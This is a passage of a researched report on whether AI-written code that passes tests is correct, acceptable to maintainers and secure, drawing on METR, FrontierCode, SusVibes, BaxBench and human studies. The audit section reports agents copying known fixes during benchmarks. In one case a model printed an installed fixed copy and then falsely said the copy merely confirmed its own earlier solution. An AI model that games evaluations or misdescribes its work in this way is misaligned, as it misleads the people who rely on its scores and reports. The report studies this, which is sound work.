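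Before the correction, the models' average test score was 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate. After it, the gap was 24.2 points. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If *p* is the share of tasks on which a patch passes the tests and *m* is the share on which the maintainers accept it, then

- *p* − *m* = 34.9
- *p* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2

which gives *p* ≈ 57.6% and *m* ≈ 22.7%. The corrected acceptance rate is then about 33.4%. In other words, the maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed, or 58% after the correction. That leaves about 42% that they would reject even allowing for noise, which METR's summary describes as "roughly half".

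The correction is uncertain. METR gives the 24.2-point gap a standard error of 2.7, but this treats the 68% as exact, even though that figure comes from only 47 patches. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are already part of their projects. That would have raised the 68% and made the corrected gap too large. On the other hand, dividing by 0.68 adjusts only for good patches that reviewers reject. If they also accept some bad ones, the models' corrected scores are too high.

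METR also tried a lower bar, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this bar. The models' corrected scores were still only about half their test scores, so minor objections can't explain the whole gap.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, although tests can fail good code. Maintainers did review 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and the tests had failed a valid patch on only one of those issues. This rate is rough because METR didn't pick the patches at random, but adjusting for it barely changed the results.

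### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

The maintainers chose between three main reasons for a rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't correctly resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch does damage elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is too long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Only the first two mean that the code is wrong, so METR's result doesn't show that half of all passing patches don't work.

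METR charts the reasons maintainers rejected each model's patches, without giving figures, and describes how the mix changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed on core functionality. The acceptance rate hardly rose with Claude Opus 4. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed, but maintainers rejected them for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. A model can therefore score higher on tests and write more correct code without producing much more code that maintainers would accept.

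The audits in the previous section suggest that between one in ten and one in five passing patches are wrong, depending on how strict the rule is. METR's maintainers rejected about six in ten passing patches before the correction. If the audits' rates also hold for METR's patches, wrong code would account for roughly a sixth to a third of the rejections, and quality and taste for most of the rest. But the samples differ, and the share of wrong code may be higher because maintainers can settle many of the cases that Wang and colleagues left undecided.

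### Is the gap growing?

Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than corrected acceptance rates, but the evidence for this trend is weak. The estimate is based on five models and has a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

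The gap itself is much better established, because it appeared in all three projects. After the correction, it was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The spread also suggests that the average could be quite different for other projects, although pytest had only one reviewer, so its figure may partly reflect that person's standards.

METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers would accept the code. The exact values are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but METR is confident that relying on tests overstates the horizon by a large amount.

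### One attempt and no feedback

METR's study measures how useful an agent's first draft is, as a benchmark score does. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets feedback and revises the patch. METR does not claim that the agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards.

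The reviews covered one benchmark and one harness, and the decisions were hypothetical, unlike those behind companies' merge and revert rates. The results also left out GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* pointed out at the time, and several stronger models have appeared since. Newer agents may write cleaner code, so the 24.2 points describe models up to late 2025.

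METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers an AI agent's work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. The tasks were small, with human patches averaging about 17 lines, compared with over 500 in an earlier METR study. The researchers spent a few hours refining the agent's instructions, including those on testing its work and submitting it properly. They then picked one run per task at random and judged by hand whether the project could merge the result without substantial extra work.

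The agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood, because it had too few tests, broke the project's formatting rules, or was poor in other ways. In this study the agents had instructions about testing, so it was fair to fault them for missing tests. But the study used a single model, and METR's own staff judged the code without human patches for comparison, so it is unknown how many human patches the same reviewers would have rejected. The 2026 study fixed these weaknesses but used easier tasks.

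### FrontierCode

Both studies needed a person to read every patch. With its benchmark FrontierCode, the company Cognition tries to write down a maintainer's standards once so that software can apply them to any number of patches. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure good code.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, first released in June 2026, with 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They wrote a list of criteria for every task and marked some as blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score based on the whole list.

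Some criteria are ordinary functional tests, which a language model can adapt to the names and wording an agent has chosen so that a valid solution doesn't fail for trivial reasons. The grading software also runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem. It can limit which files a patch may change and by how much, and a language model reviews the patch's style and design.

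Code that produces the right output can still fail. In one task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, the agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning the program prints. The function adds "warning:" to the text and sends it to standard error, the usual channel for error messages. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the other lines straight to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

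Other criteria are harder to classify, such as those that Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces under the name "thoroughness". In one example, the user mentions a bug in one part of the code, and a similar part nearby has the same bug. A patch that fixes only the first part does what the user asked but leaves the program faulty. Whether to call it incorrect depends on how one reads the request, as with the numeric passwords in SWE-ABS.

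At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores: 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Version 2.0, released on 27 October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

The most recent scores come from the launch of GPT-6.2, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates to 17 November. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* lists 45.6% for Claude Fable 5.2, 44.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 43.8% for GPT-6.2 Sol. These are probably OpenAI's own figures for version 2.0, and the top score is almost the same as in October.

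A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so a score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of the patches cleared every blocker, not that maintainers would merge 45.5% of them. The score also doesn't show how many *working* patches are unacceptable, because a patch gets zero whether it fails a functional test or misplaces a line of logging. METR's study remains the better evidence on that question, although it tested older models.

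Outsiders also can't check whether the blockers are reasonable, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers. Epoch AI's page *FrontierCode 1.1*, which republishes the scores for that version, is labeled "Not enough info". One claim about the benchmark's accuracy is also unclear. Lu and colleagues give 81% once as the reduction in false positives compared with SWE-bench Pro, and once as the reduction in all misclassifications, which also include correct patches that fail.

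In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request merged in the original project, and Cognition's reviews frequently found edge cases that the merged code had missed. In one project, an AI agent auditing the tasks found a security vulnerability in the original code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after a person confirmed it.

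## How often is working code insecure?

On benchmarks of security-sensitive tasks, between about a quarter and nearly nine tenths of the AI-written code that passes its functional tests has a flaw an attacker could use, depending on the model and the benchmark. The share has fallen as models have improved, but in September 2026 it was still more than half for two of the strongest models on SusVibes, a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities. These figures come from tasks where a security mistake is easy to make, so the rate for everyday programming is probably lower.

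Researchers usually report the percentage of tasks for which the code works, *f*, and the percentage for which it both works and is secure, *s*. The share of working code that is insecure is then 1 − *s*/*f*. For example, if an agent scores 80% and 20%, three quarters of its working code is insecure.

### Scanners, exploits and old fixes

A static scanner checks code, without running it, for patterns that often indicate a flaw. In `last_lines`, the function from the first section, it might report path traversal because a file name reaches `open` without a check. Scanners take little effort to run, and they can find flaws that nobody was looking for. But they often can't determine whether another part of the program has already checked the file name, so they raise false alarms. They also miss flaws that fit none of their patterns. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) manually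 checked 120 pieces of AI-written code that the scanner Semgrep had flagged. They found 11% vulnerable, 39% risky under certain conditions, and 50% harmless.

The best-known early study, *Asleep at the Keyboard* (Pearce and colleagues, 2021), tested GitHub Copilot, then a new autocomplete tool, on 89 small programming tasks in which a particular flaw would be easy to introduce. About 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable, judged largely by a scanner. The study didn't test whether the programs worked, so the 40% is not a rate for working code, and the model it tested is long out of date.

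An exploit is a program that carries out an attack. To attack a website that uses `last_lines`, a researcher could put a random string in a file outside the logs folder, then request that file using a name that begins with two dots. If the website returns the string, the flaw is real, whatever the code looks like. The same exploit can test programs written in different languages, as long as they answer the same requests. But it tries only the attacks that somebody thought of, so a program that withstands it may still be vulnerable to others. Exploits also take expert effort to write.

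The third method reuses tests from old security fixes. When developers repair a vulnerability, they often add tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code, and a benchmark can run those tests on an agent's version of the same feature. This lets the benchmark cover large projects and flaws that people really made. But the tests usually check for one known flaw and will miss any new one that the agent introduces. They can also be too strict if they depend on how the developers wrote the fix, as with the scikit-learn test that required a particular warning.

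### BaxBench

BaxBench, released in 2025, attacks model-written backends with exploits that security experts wrote by hand. A backend is the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers requests. The model receives a description of the requests that the application must answer and writes the complete backend. There are 28 applications, such as a login service, and the model writes each one in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The benchmark starts each application in an isolated environment and runs functional tests and the exploits against it.

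In the original results, the best model, OpenAI's o1, produced working code for about 60% of the tasks. On average, exploits succeeded against around half of each model's working programs.

Newer models do better. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working code for 81% of the tasks and working, secure code for 60%, so about a quarter of its working programs were insecure. They left out attacks that exhaust a server's memory or processing time, because those exploits often penalised programs for limits that the task had never set.

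The benchmark's own leaderboard includes such attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 56.1% there for code that is both correct and secure, according to Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*. When the prompt names the weaknesses the exploits target, the score rises to 68.6%. The model's functional score with that prompt is 81%, so about 15% of its working programs can still be exploited through a weakness named in the prompt.

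Farinha also had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, write the 28 applications in each of two Python frameworks. In one framework, 23 programs worked, and 7 of those (30%) did not count as secure. In the other, 24 worked, and 6 of those (25%) did not count as secure. Some of these 13 programs may be safe, because the security tests for two of the applications always end without a result and can never show that a program is secure. Farinha was evaluating his own tool, but these runs did not use it.

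Functional tests can also penalise secure code. When Farinha gave models a list of security requirements, some programs became stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but BaxBench's functional test registers a user with the password "pass1". The program rejected that password, so BaxBench counted it as broken.

#### Better exploits find more flaws

Von Arx and colleagues examined how much BaxBench's exploits miss by having GPT-5 write a second set for the same 28 applications. The model listed possible vulnerabilities in working solutions and wrote an exploit for each. It then made an altered copy of a solution, adding the vulnerability if the solution was safe or fixing it if not. For this step, it had a description of the vulnerability but not the exploit's code. The researchers kept an exploit only if it succeeded against the vulnerable version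 and failed against the safe one.

Run on the same programs, the new exploits more than doubled the number marked insecure. The researchers checked all 71 exploits by hand and found one unsound, so false alarms can't explain much of the increase. In 6 of the 28 applications, the new set included a kind of attack that the experts' set left out. For instance, BaxBench tested some file-handling programs only for path traversal, although an attacker might also be able to make them run commands on the server. The experts' exploits caught some flaws that the new ones missed, mostly passwords stored as plain text. Since neither set is complete, the quarter of Sonnet 4.5's working programs that failed is a minimum for the share that are insecure.

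The researchers then used the same method to create 40 new applications. Sonnet 4.5 wrote working code for 83% of these tasks and secure, working code for 36%, so about 57% of its working programs were insecure. Stricter exploits are probably the main reason for the difference from BaxBench. Harder tasks don't explain it very well, because the figures were almost the same, at 81% and 36%, on the ten simplest applications, each of which answers only one kind of request.

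### How SusVibes turns a fix into a task

BaxBench's programs are written from scratch, but coding agents mostly change existing software. SusVibes, from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, tests this kind of work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the final version at ICML in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an agent and accepting the code with little supervision.

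The preprint by Zhao and colleagues describes how they built the tasks.

1. They collected more than 20,000 changes in which developers had fixed a vulnerability. About 3,000 of these were in Python. They kept fixes for reasonably modern versions of Python that also changed the project's tests.
2. They split each fix into the part that repaired the program and the part that changed the tests. The new tests became the security tests, and the tests that the project already had became the functional tests.
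3. They went back to the code as it stood just before the fix, with the vulnerability still in it. A coding agent deleted the vulnerable feature along with enough of the surrounding code to leave a coherent gap.
4. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature, in the style of a GitHub issue and without hints about how to write it.
5. A third agent compared the request with the fixed version of the feature, line by line. If some of the code went beyond what the request asked for, the process returned to step 3 and deleted a larger area.
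6. The researchers ran the tests on three versions of the project and kept the task only if the results matched the table below.

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Old feature, with the vulnerability | Pass | Fail |
| Fixed feature | Pass | Pass |

The middle row matters most. It means that, for every task, someone has already written code that passes all the functional tests but contains the security flaw, so those tests are known to miss it. SusVibes can therefore show how often agents write insecure code in such cases, but not how common such cases are.

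One task, from Django, concerns the function that checks a user's password. This check is deliberately slow, and Django takes about as long when the username doesn't exist, so that response times don't reveal which usernames do. The version by SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 returned immediately if the account had no usable password. It gave the right answer and passed the functional tests, but an attacker could time the responses to work out that certain usernames existed.

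The final version of SusVibes has 186 tasks from 100 projects. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the most working code, passed the functional tests on 57% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. On average, the 12 combinations of model and harness passed both sets of tests on less than 10% of tasks. The preprint had 200 tasks and reported 61% and 10.5% for the same agent, and both pairs of figures are still cited.

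Some of the 79.3% may be good code that failed the tests, as can happen with SWE-bench, but the comparison in step 5 should make this less common.

#### Telling the agent about the flaw

Zhao and colleagues also tried giving security hints to SWE-agent with Sonnet 4. Every request in the preprint's main results already ended with a general reminder to consider security. In one variant, the agent received the full list of weakness types in SusVibes and chose the relevant ones before coding. In another, the researchers told it which type of weakness the task involved.

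With the general reminder, the agent scored 61.0% on the functional tests and 10.5% on the functional and security tests together. When it chose the risks itself, it scored 52.5% and 9.5%. When the researchers named the weakness, it scored 56.0% and 10.5%. So the hints made the code work less often and did not increase the number of secure solutions.

These totals don't show that some insecure solutions became secure while some that had been both correct and secure stopped working. When left to choose for itself, the agent picked an average of 7.5 weakness types per task, although usually only one was right, and it often missed that one.

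Endor Labs, a security company that reruns SusVibes, puts the uncertainty of a single score at 2 to 3 percentage points. The 8.5-point loss is therefore probably real, but a one-point change in the secure score is within the margin of error. The final version of the study reports slightly better results for hints, with functional losses of up to 7 points and security gains of about 3. On BaxBench, naming the weaknesses raised Claude Opus 4.5's combined score by 12.5 points, so the SusVibes result doesn't hold on every benchmark.

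### Back to the moment of the mistake

SusVibes starts an agent from the code just before developers fixed a security flaw. Chen and colleagues object that developers had usually introduced the flaw earlier, when the project looked different and they were working on another request. Their benchmark, SecureVibeBench, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026, starts the agent from that earlier point.

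The researchers began with 4,993 known vulnerabilities in open-source software written in C and C++, languages where memory-handling mistakes are a common source of attacks. Each vulnerability came with a small program that proves it exists, for example by crashing the software. The researchers searched the project's history for the change that might have caused the flaw, then ran the small program against the software from before and after that change. They kept a case only if the vulnerability appeared after the change but not before it. This left 254 cases, which further checks reduced to 105 tasks from 41 projects.

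The agent receives the project from before that change, with a description of what the developer was trying to do. The researchers run the project's tests on the agent's patch and compare the results with those of the human patch. They also run the proof of the old vulnerability and use Semgrep to look for new flaws. A patch that triggers a new warning counts as "suspicious", not secure.

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. It wrote correct code for 46.7% of the tasks and code that also passed the security checks for 23.8%, so about half of its correct patches had a security problem or a warning. Some of those patches may be fine, because Semgrep raises false alarms. However, patches that were correct and only flagged as suspicious made up 4.9% of the total across the study, so the old vulnerability accounts for most of the failures.

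The tests also included Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5. Claude Code wrote correct code for 48.6% of the tasks, the most of any agent, and Codex matched SWE-agent's 46.7%. Neither had an especially high secure score, because more of their correct patches were vulnerable or suspicious.

### Newer models

Early results from SusVibes gave little sign that better programming would bring better security. On the preprint's tasks, Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code passed the functional tests 34.5% of the time, up from 15.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both models had a secure score of 4.5%. In SWE-agent, the functional score rose from 19.5% to 38.0% between the two models, and the secure score rose from 7.0% to 11.0%.

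Since then, security has clearly improved. The table below combines the June 2026 leaderboard from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with the results in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026), published for the same company in September. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in coding agent. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

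| Model and harness | Published | Functional | Functional and secure | Working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | June 2026 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | June 2026 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | June 2026 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | June 2026 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | June 2026 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
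| GPT-5.5, Cursor | June 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Fable 5.1's secure score is about six times Sonnet 4's in the same harness. Even so, only 67 of the 156 solutions that passed the functional tests also passed the security tests.

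One of Fable 5.1's successes was in Vyper, a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run). The old code stored an array's new length before copying its contents, so a later safety check could allow memory access it should have blocked. The secure version copies the contents first. According to Haynes, restoring the old order would not cause any functional test to fail.

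The secure share of working code rose from roughly 30% for Claude Fable 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 42% for the two new models, which is why Haynes describes them as a step change. But Opus 5 had already reached 43.9%, slightly more than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 produces secure, working code more often than Opus 5 only because more of its code works.

Haynes also thinks the similar results for Fable 5.1 and Astra, which come from different companies, point to a property of the problem rather than a weakness in one model. The sample is too small to give that argument much support. With 156 working solutions, Fable 5.1's true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 51%.

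#### Can anyone else confirm the rise?

Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits from worry about insecure code, but its setup seems to reproduce the academic results. For Sonnet 4 in Claude Code, it found 45.3% of solutions functional and 6.1% secure, compared with 44.0% and 6.0% in the SusVibes preprint. With SWE-agent, it found 55.3% and 7.8%, a few points below the final paper. The tasks weren't identical, since the September counts imply a set of about 179.

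The academic results cover older models, so they can't confirm the latest scores, but they do support the trend toward more secure code. On BaxBench, exploits worked against about half of the average model's working programs in early 2025, and against about a quarter of Sonnet 4.5's later that year. This exaggerates the progress because it compares an average with a strong model.

Veracode, another company that sells security tools, has a longer series of results. It runs its own scanner on code from many models, and the average share of secure code rose from about 55% in 2025 to 62% in October 2026. This improvement is much smaller than the one on SusVibes, but an average over many models will move more slowly than the best scores, and the scanner measures something different from tests of a known flaw. All three series are improving, though none is close to 100%.

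### Memorised fixes, scoring and the harness

The fixes behind SusVibes are public, and some models have seen them in training. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, June 2026) reports an audit of Endor Labs' runs that found 182 confirmed cases of what the company considers cheating. In 137 of them, the model had reproduced a fix from memory. The signs included long comments copied word for word from the developers' code, including typos, and official vulnerability numbers that were not in the task.

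In most of the other cases, the agent had taken the fix from the project's history or the web. Six agents found a copy of the fix in their own working environment. In a task from Mako, a Python library, Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of the fixed version and printed its source code. It then wrote that this code confirmed a solution it had already worked out, but Compagna found no earlier draft, and the final code matched the installed copy character for character.

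After the audit, Opus 4.8's secure score in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%, and its functional score fell from 80.7% to 73.7%. In Cursor, its secure score fell from 24.7% to 20.7%. Its security performance had looked among the best, but the audited scores were fairly ordinary.

Using a remembered fix is legitimate and makes software safer, but it is little evidence of how well a model will write new features, which have no known fix to recall. Memorisation would therefore make the scores too high as predictions for new code. Some memorised solutions are hard to detect because a model can recall the idea and write different code for it. The problem may grow as newer models train on more recent data.

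The audit also found scoring errors. The original method counted failed tests and allowed a set number of known failures. In one task from Pillow, an image library, the allowance was three and only two tests failed, so the solution counted as secure even though one of the failures was the security test. In other tasks, the method rejected solutions that had passed their security tests. Endor Labs now checks the security tests individually. In the re-evaluation, GPT-5.4's secure score in Codex rose by 4.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.3.

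The harness can affect functional and secure scores differently. GPT-5.5 passed the functional tests on 84.9% of tasks in Cursor and 62.6% in Codex, but its secure scores were only 1.6 points apart, so nearly all the extra working code in Cursor was insecure. For Opus 4.8, the functional scores in Cursor and Claude Code differed by only 1.7 points, while the secure scores differed by 6.2. Time limits can also lower secure scores, because a task without a finished solution can't count as secure. Astra ran out of time on 29 tasks in the September run, compared with 15 for Opus 5.

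### Do the chosen tasks overstate the problem?

Every task in SusVibes and SecureVibeBench was chosen because a developer once introduced a vulnerability while doing it. Most programming tasks carry no such risk, so Fable 5.1's 57% doesn't show that more than half of its everyday code is insecure. If one task in ten carried this risk, the rest were harmless, and the failure rate stayed the same, about 6% of the working code would be insecure. The one in ten is only an assumption, and none of these benchmarks provides the data to measure the real share.

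The selection of tasks also makes comparisons with people misleading. The original developers would score zero on SusVibes, because the researchers chose tasks that those developers had failed. An agent that scores 37.4% has done better than they did on these tasks, but it isn't necessarily a safer programmer. People would likewise look better than an agent on tasks chosen because the agent had failed them. SecureVibeBench has the same limitation, although Chen and colleagues designed it partly to allow a fair comparison.

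Their scanner results are a little more informative, because Semgrep looks for flaws other than the one that led to the selection. It found new warnings in 4.9% of cases when they compared the agents' code with the project before the change, and in 2.6% when they compared it with the human patch. About half of the warnings therefore have a counterpart in the human code. With so many false alarms, these results are only weak evidence that agents introduce more flaws than people.

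Sonnet 4.5's working code was also often insecure on tasks that don't come from past mistakes. It was insecure in about a quarter of cases on BaxBench and 57% on the 40 new applications by von Arx and colleagues. So the high rates are not just a result of picking tasks on which people had failed. But neither set is a random sample of programming. The new applications were generated to be open to attack if someone wrote them carelessly, and any backend on the internet has to deal with hostile input.

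With a broader choice of tasks, it becomes less clear what counts as a flaw. Farinha describes DualGauge, a benchmark of short Python programs. One task is to write a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers. A security test calls the function for the number at position 10^15, which it should reject because the calculation would tie up the computer. That would be a sensible precaution on a public website, but it hardly matters in a student's homework. The language model that judges DualGauge's results passed a version that was still calculating when the system stopped it after a minute.

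For tasks that are exposed to attackers, the published rates may understate how often working code is insecure. SusVibes has fewer than four security tests per task on average, all aimed at a flaw developers had already found. A solution can pass them and still contain a different vulnerability. The second set of exploits for BaxBench shows how many more flaws a wider search can find.

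## What happens when people write and ship code with AI assistants?

It is still unclear whether people who program with AI assistants write less secure code than people who work without them. The two best-known experiments had conflicting results, and both used models that are long out of date. Newer data from real projects show no sudden rise in faulty code. But these data mostly cover faults that people noticed soon after the code was added, and security flaws can go unnoticed for much longer.

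Benchmarks can't settle this question because they test code that an agent writes by itself. A programmer might correct the agent's code before using it, or might check it less carefully than their own.

### Two experiments from 2022

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 33 people an AI assistant and had 14 others work without one. Most were university students, and about 15% were professional programmers. The assistant ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's current coding tool. Both groups could search the web and had up to two hours for a set of short tasks where security mistakes are easy to make. Two of the researchers graded the answers. The table shows how many answers were secure, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

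| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 7 of 33 (21%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Sign a message | 1 of 33 (3%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Open files from one folder only | 4 of 33 (12%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Add an entry to a database | 12 of 33 (36%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Format a number in C | 7 of 33 (21%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

The file task is prone to path traversal, the same flaw as in `last_lines`. The assistant often suggested checking that the path begins with "/safedir", the permitted folder. But `/safedir/../passwords.txt` passes that check and still leads out of the folder. Fifteen of the assisted participants wrote a function that opened the permitted files correctly, and ten of those functions had no effective protection. In the other group, one of the five functions that opened the permitted files correctly had no effective protection.

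Some participants tested their code. In the signing task, one of them took the assistant's answer, added a missing library, wrote tests and, once the code passed, submitted a solution that was correct but insecure.

On every task, assisted participants also rated their answers as more secure than unassisted participants rated theirs. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to have insecure answers. On the file task, assisted participants with insecure solutions rated their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions, although only four people were in the secure group.

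Perry and colleagues describe the assisted code as "significantly less secure", which is a little stronger than their data allow. After they adjusted for experience and security training, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. No single task showed a significant effect after they corrected for testing several at once. For the database task, the share of unassisted participants whose code was open to attack is 7% in the text but 21% in the results table. The difference between the groups is statistically significant only with the lower figure.

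In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect. Pearce had led the earlier study in which about 40% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable, but that study tested Copilot without human programmers. In the new study, 58 students had two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping list. Half the students, chosen at random, got suggestions from a small version of Codex as they typed. Three of the researchers then reviewed all the code together, without knowing which group had written it, and recorded the security flaws they found.

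The researchers tested whether they could rule out that assisted students wrote over 10% more severe flaws per line than the other students. They could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06), even though the assisted students averaged 22% fewer severe flaws per line in those functions. However, the assisted students' passing functions had slightly more severe flaws each, averaging 2.24 compared with 2.14 for the other students.

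Both groups therefore wrote code that passed its tests and contained, on average, more than two severe flaws per function. The standard was strict, since a function counted as flawed if it didn't check for a null pointer (a memory address that leads nowhere). But some flaws were serious by any standard. One student submitted a function the assistant had suggested, which writes an item's name into a fixed amount of memory. It passed the basic tests, but a long enough name would overwrite the memory after it.

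Sandoval and colleagues also traced each flaw in the assisted group's code to either the student or the model. The students wrote 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the model's suggestions were about as flawed as the students' own code.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Perry and colleagues found the clearest harm in tasks that depend on knowing which library or setting is safe. Their one task in C showed no clear effect either. Managing memory in C is hard for everyone, so an assistant may have less room to make things worse. With so few participants, chance could also explain much of the difference.

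Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with a current model. The closest newer study is *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), in which 44 professional developers did security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on the harder tasks. Nobody produced a fully secure solution either way, so that measure can't show whether Copilot made the code more or less secure. The developers knew the researchers would assess security, yet few mentioned it to Copilot, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure.

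### Identifying AI-written code in public projects

Researchers who study AI-written code in real projects first have to find it, and most rely on labels in the project's history. Programmers save their work as commits, which are recorded sets of changes with an author and a short message. Some coding tools add a line that names the tool as co-author. *LLMVul* (2026), a collection of AI-written C and C++ functions, treats these automatic lines as strong evidence of AI authorship, and phrases that developers type themselves, such as "generated with ChatGPT", as slightly weaker evidence.

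Both kinds of label are easy to remove, and some tools never add one. A study that looks for only one kind can miss most of an agent's work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, combined several methods and found about 850,000 commits by Claude Code, which mostly appears as a co-author and seldom through its own account. Studies can also mistake human work for an agent's, since a human contributor can share a name with a tool.

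These errors affect any comparison with human code. Commits without an AI label usually count as human-written, so the human group contains an unknown amount of AI-written code, which tends to hide real differences between the groups. The labelled commits may also be unusual, because developers who keep the label may work differently from those who remove it.

Subject to that caution, the census found that developers reverted (undid) commits by Claude Code and Aider, another coding agent, less often than human commits, and commits by OpenHands slightly more often.

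*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) looks for flaws directly by running static scanners on code just before and just after each labelled commit from five assistants in more than 6,000 repositories. Any new warning must come from that commit, and the researchers check whether it is still there in the latest version of the project. This shows what AI-written commits add and how long it stays. Finding out whether people add less would require scanning comparable human commits in the same way, and the scanners' false alarms would affect both counts.

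All these studies examine code that someone chose to commit. *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that they miss errors a developer or an agent fixed before the commit. The error rates they report should therefore be lower than those on benchmarks, even for the same model.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

The strongest evidence against a collapse in quality comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a single business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

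The researchers used Cursor and Claude Code logs to see when each developer began using AI, then compared the developer's output before and after that point. To account for company-wide trends, they used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group. They identified AI-written pull requests by a label that the company applies, but could not observe how the company applied it. By the end, about 90% of pull requests had this label.

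Average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer. The researchers more cautiously estimate that AI use itself contributed a 46% increase. The merge rate dropped from 91% to 85%, which they regard as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo earlier work fell slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

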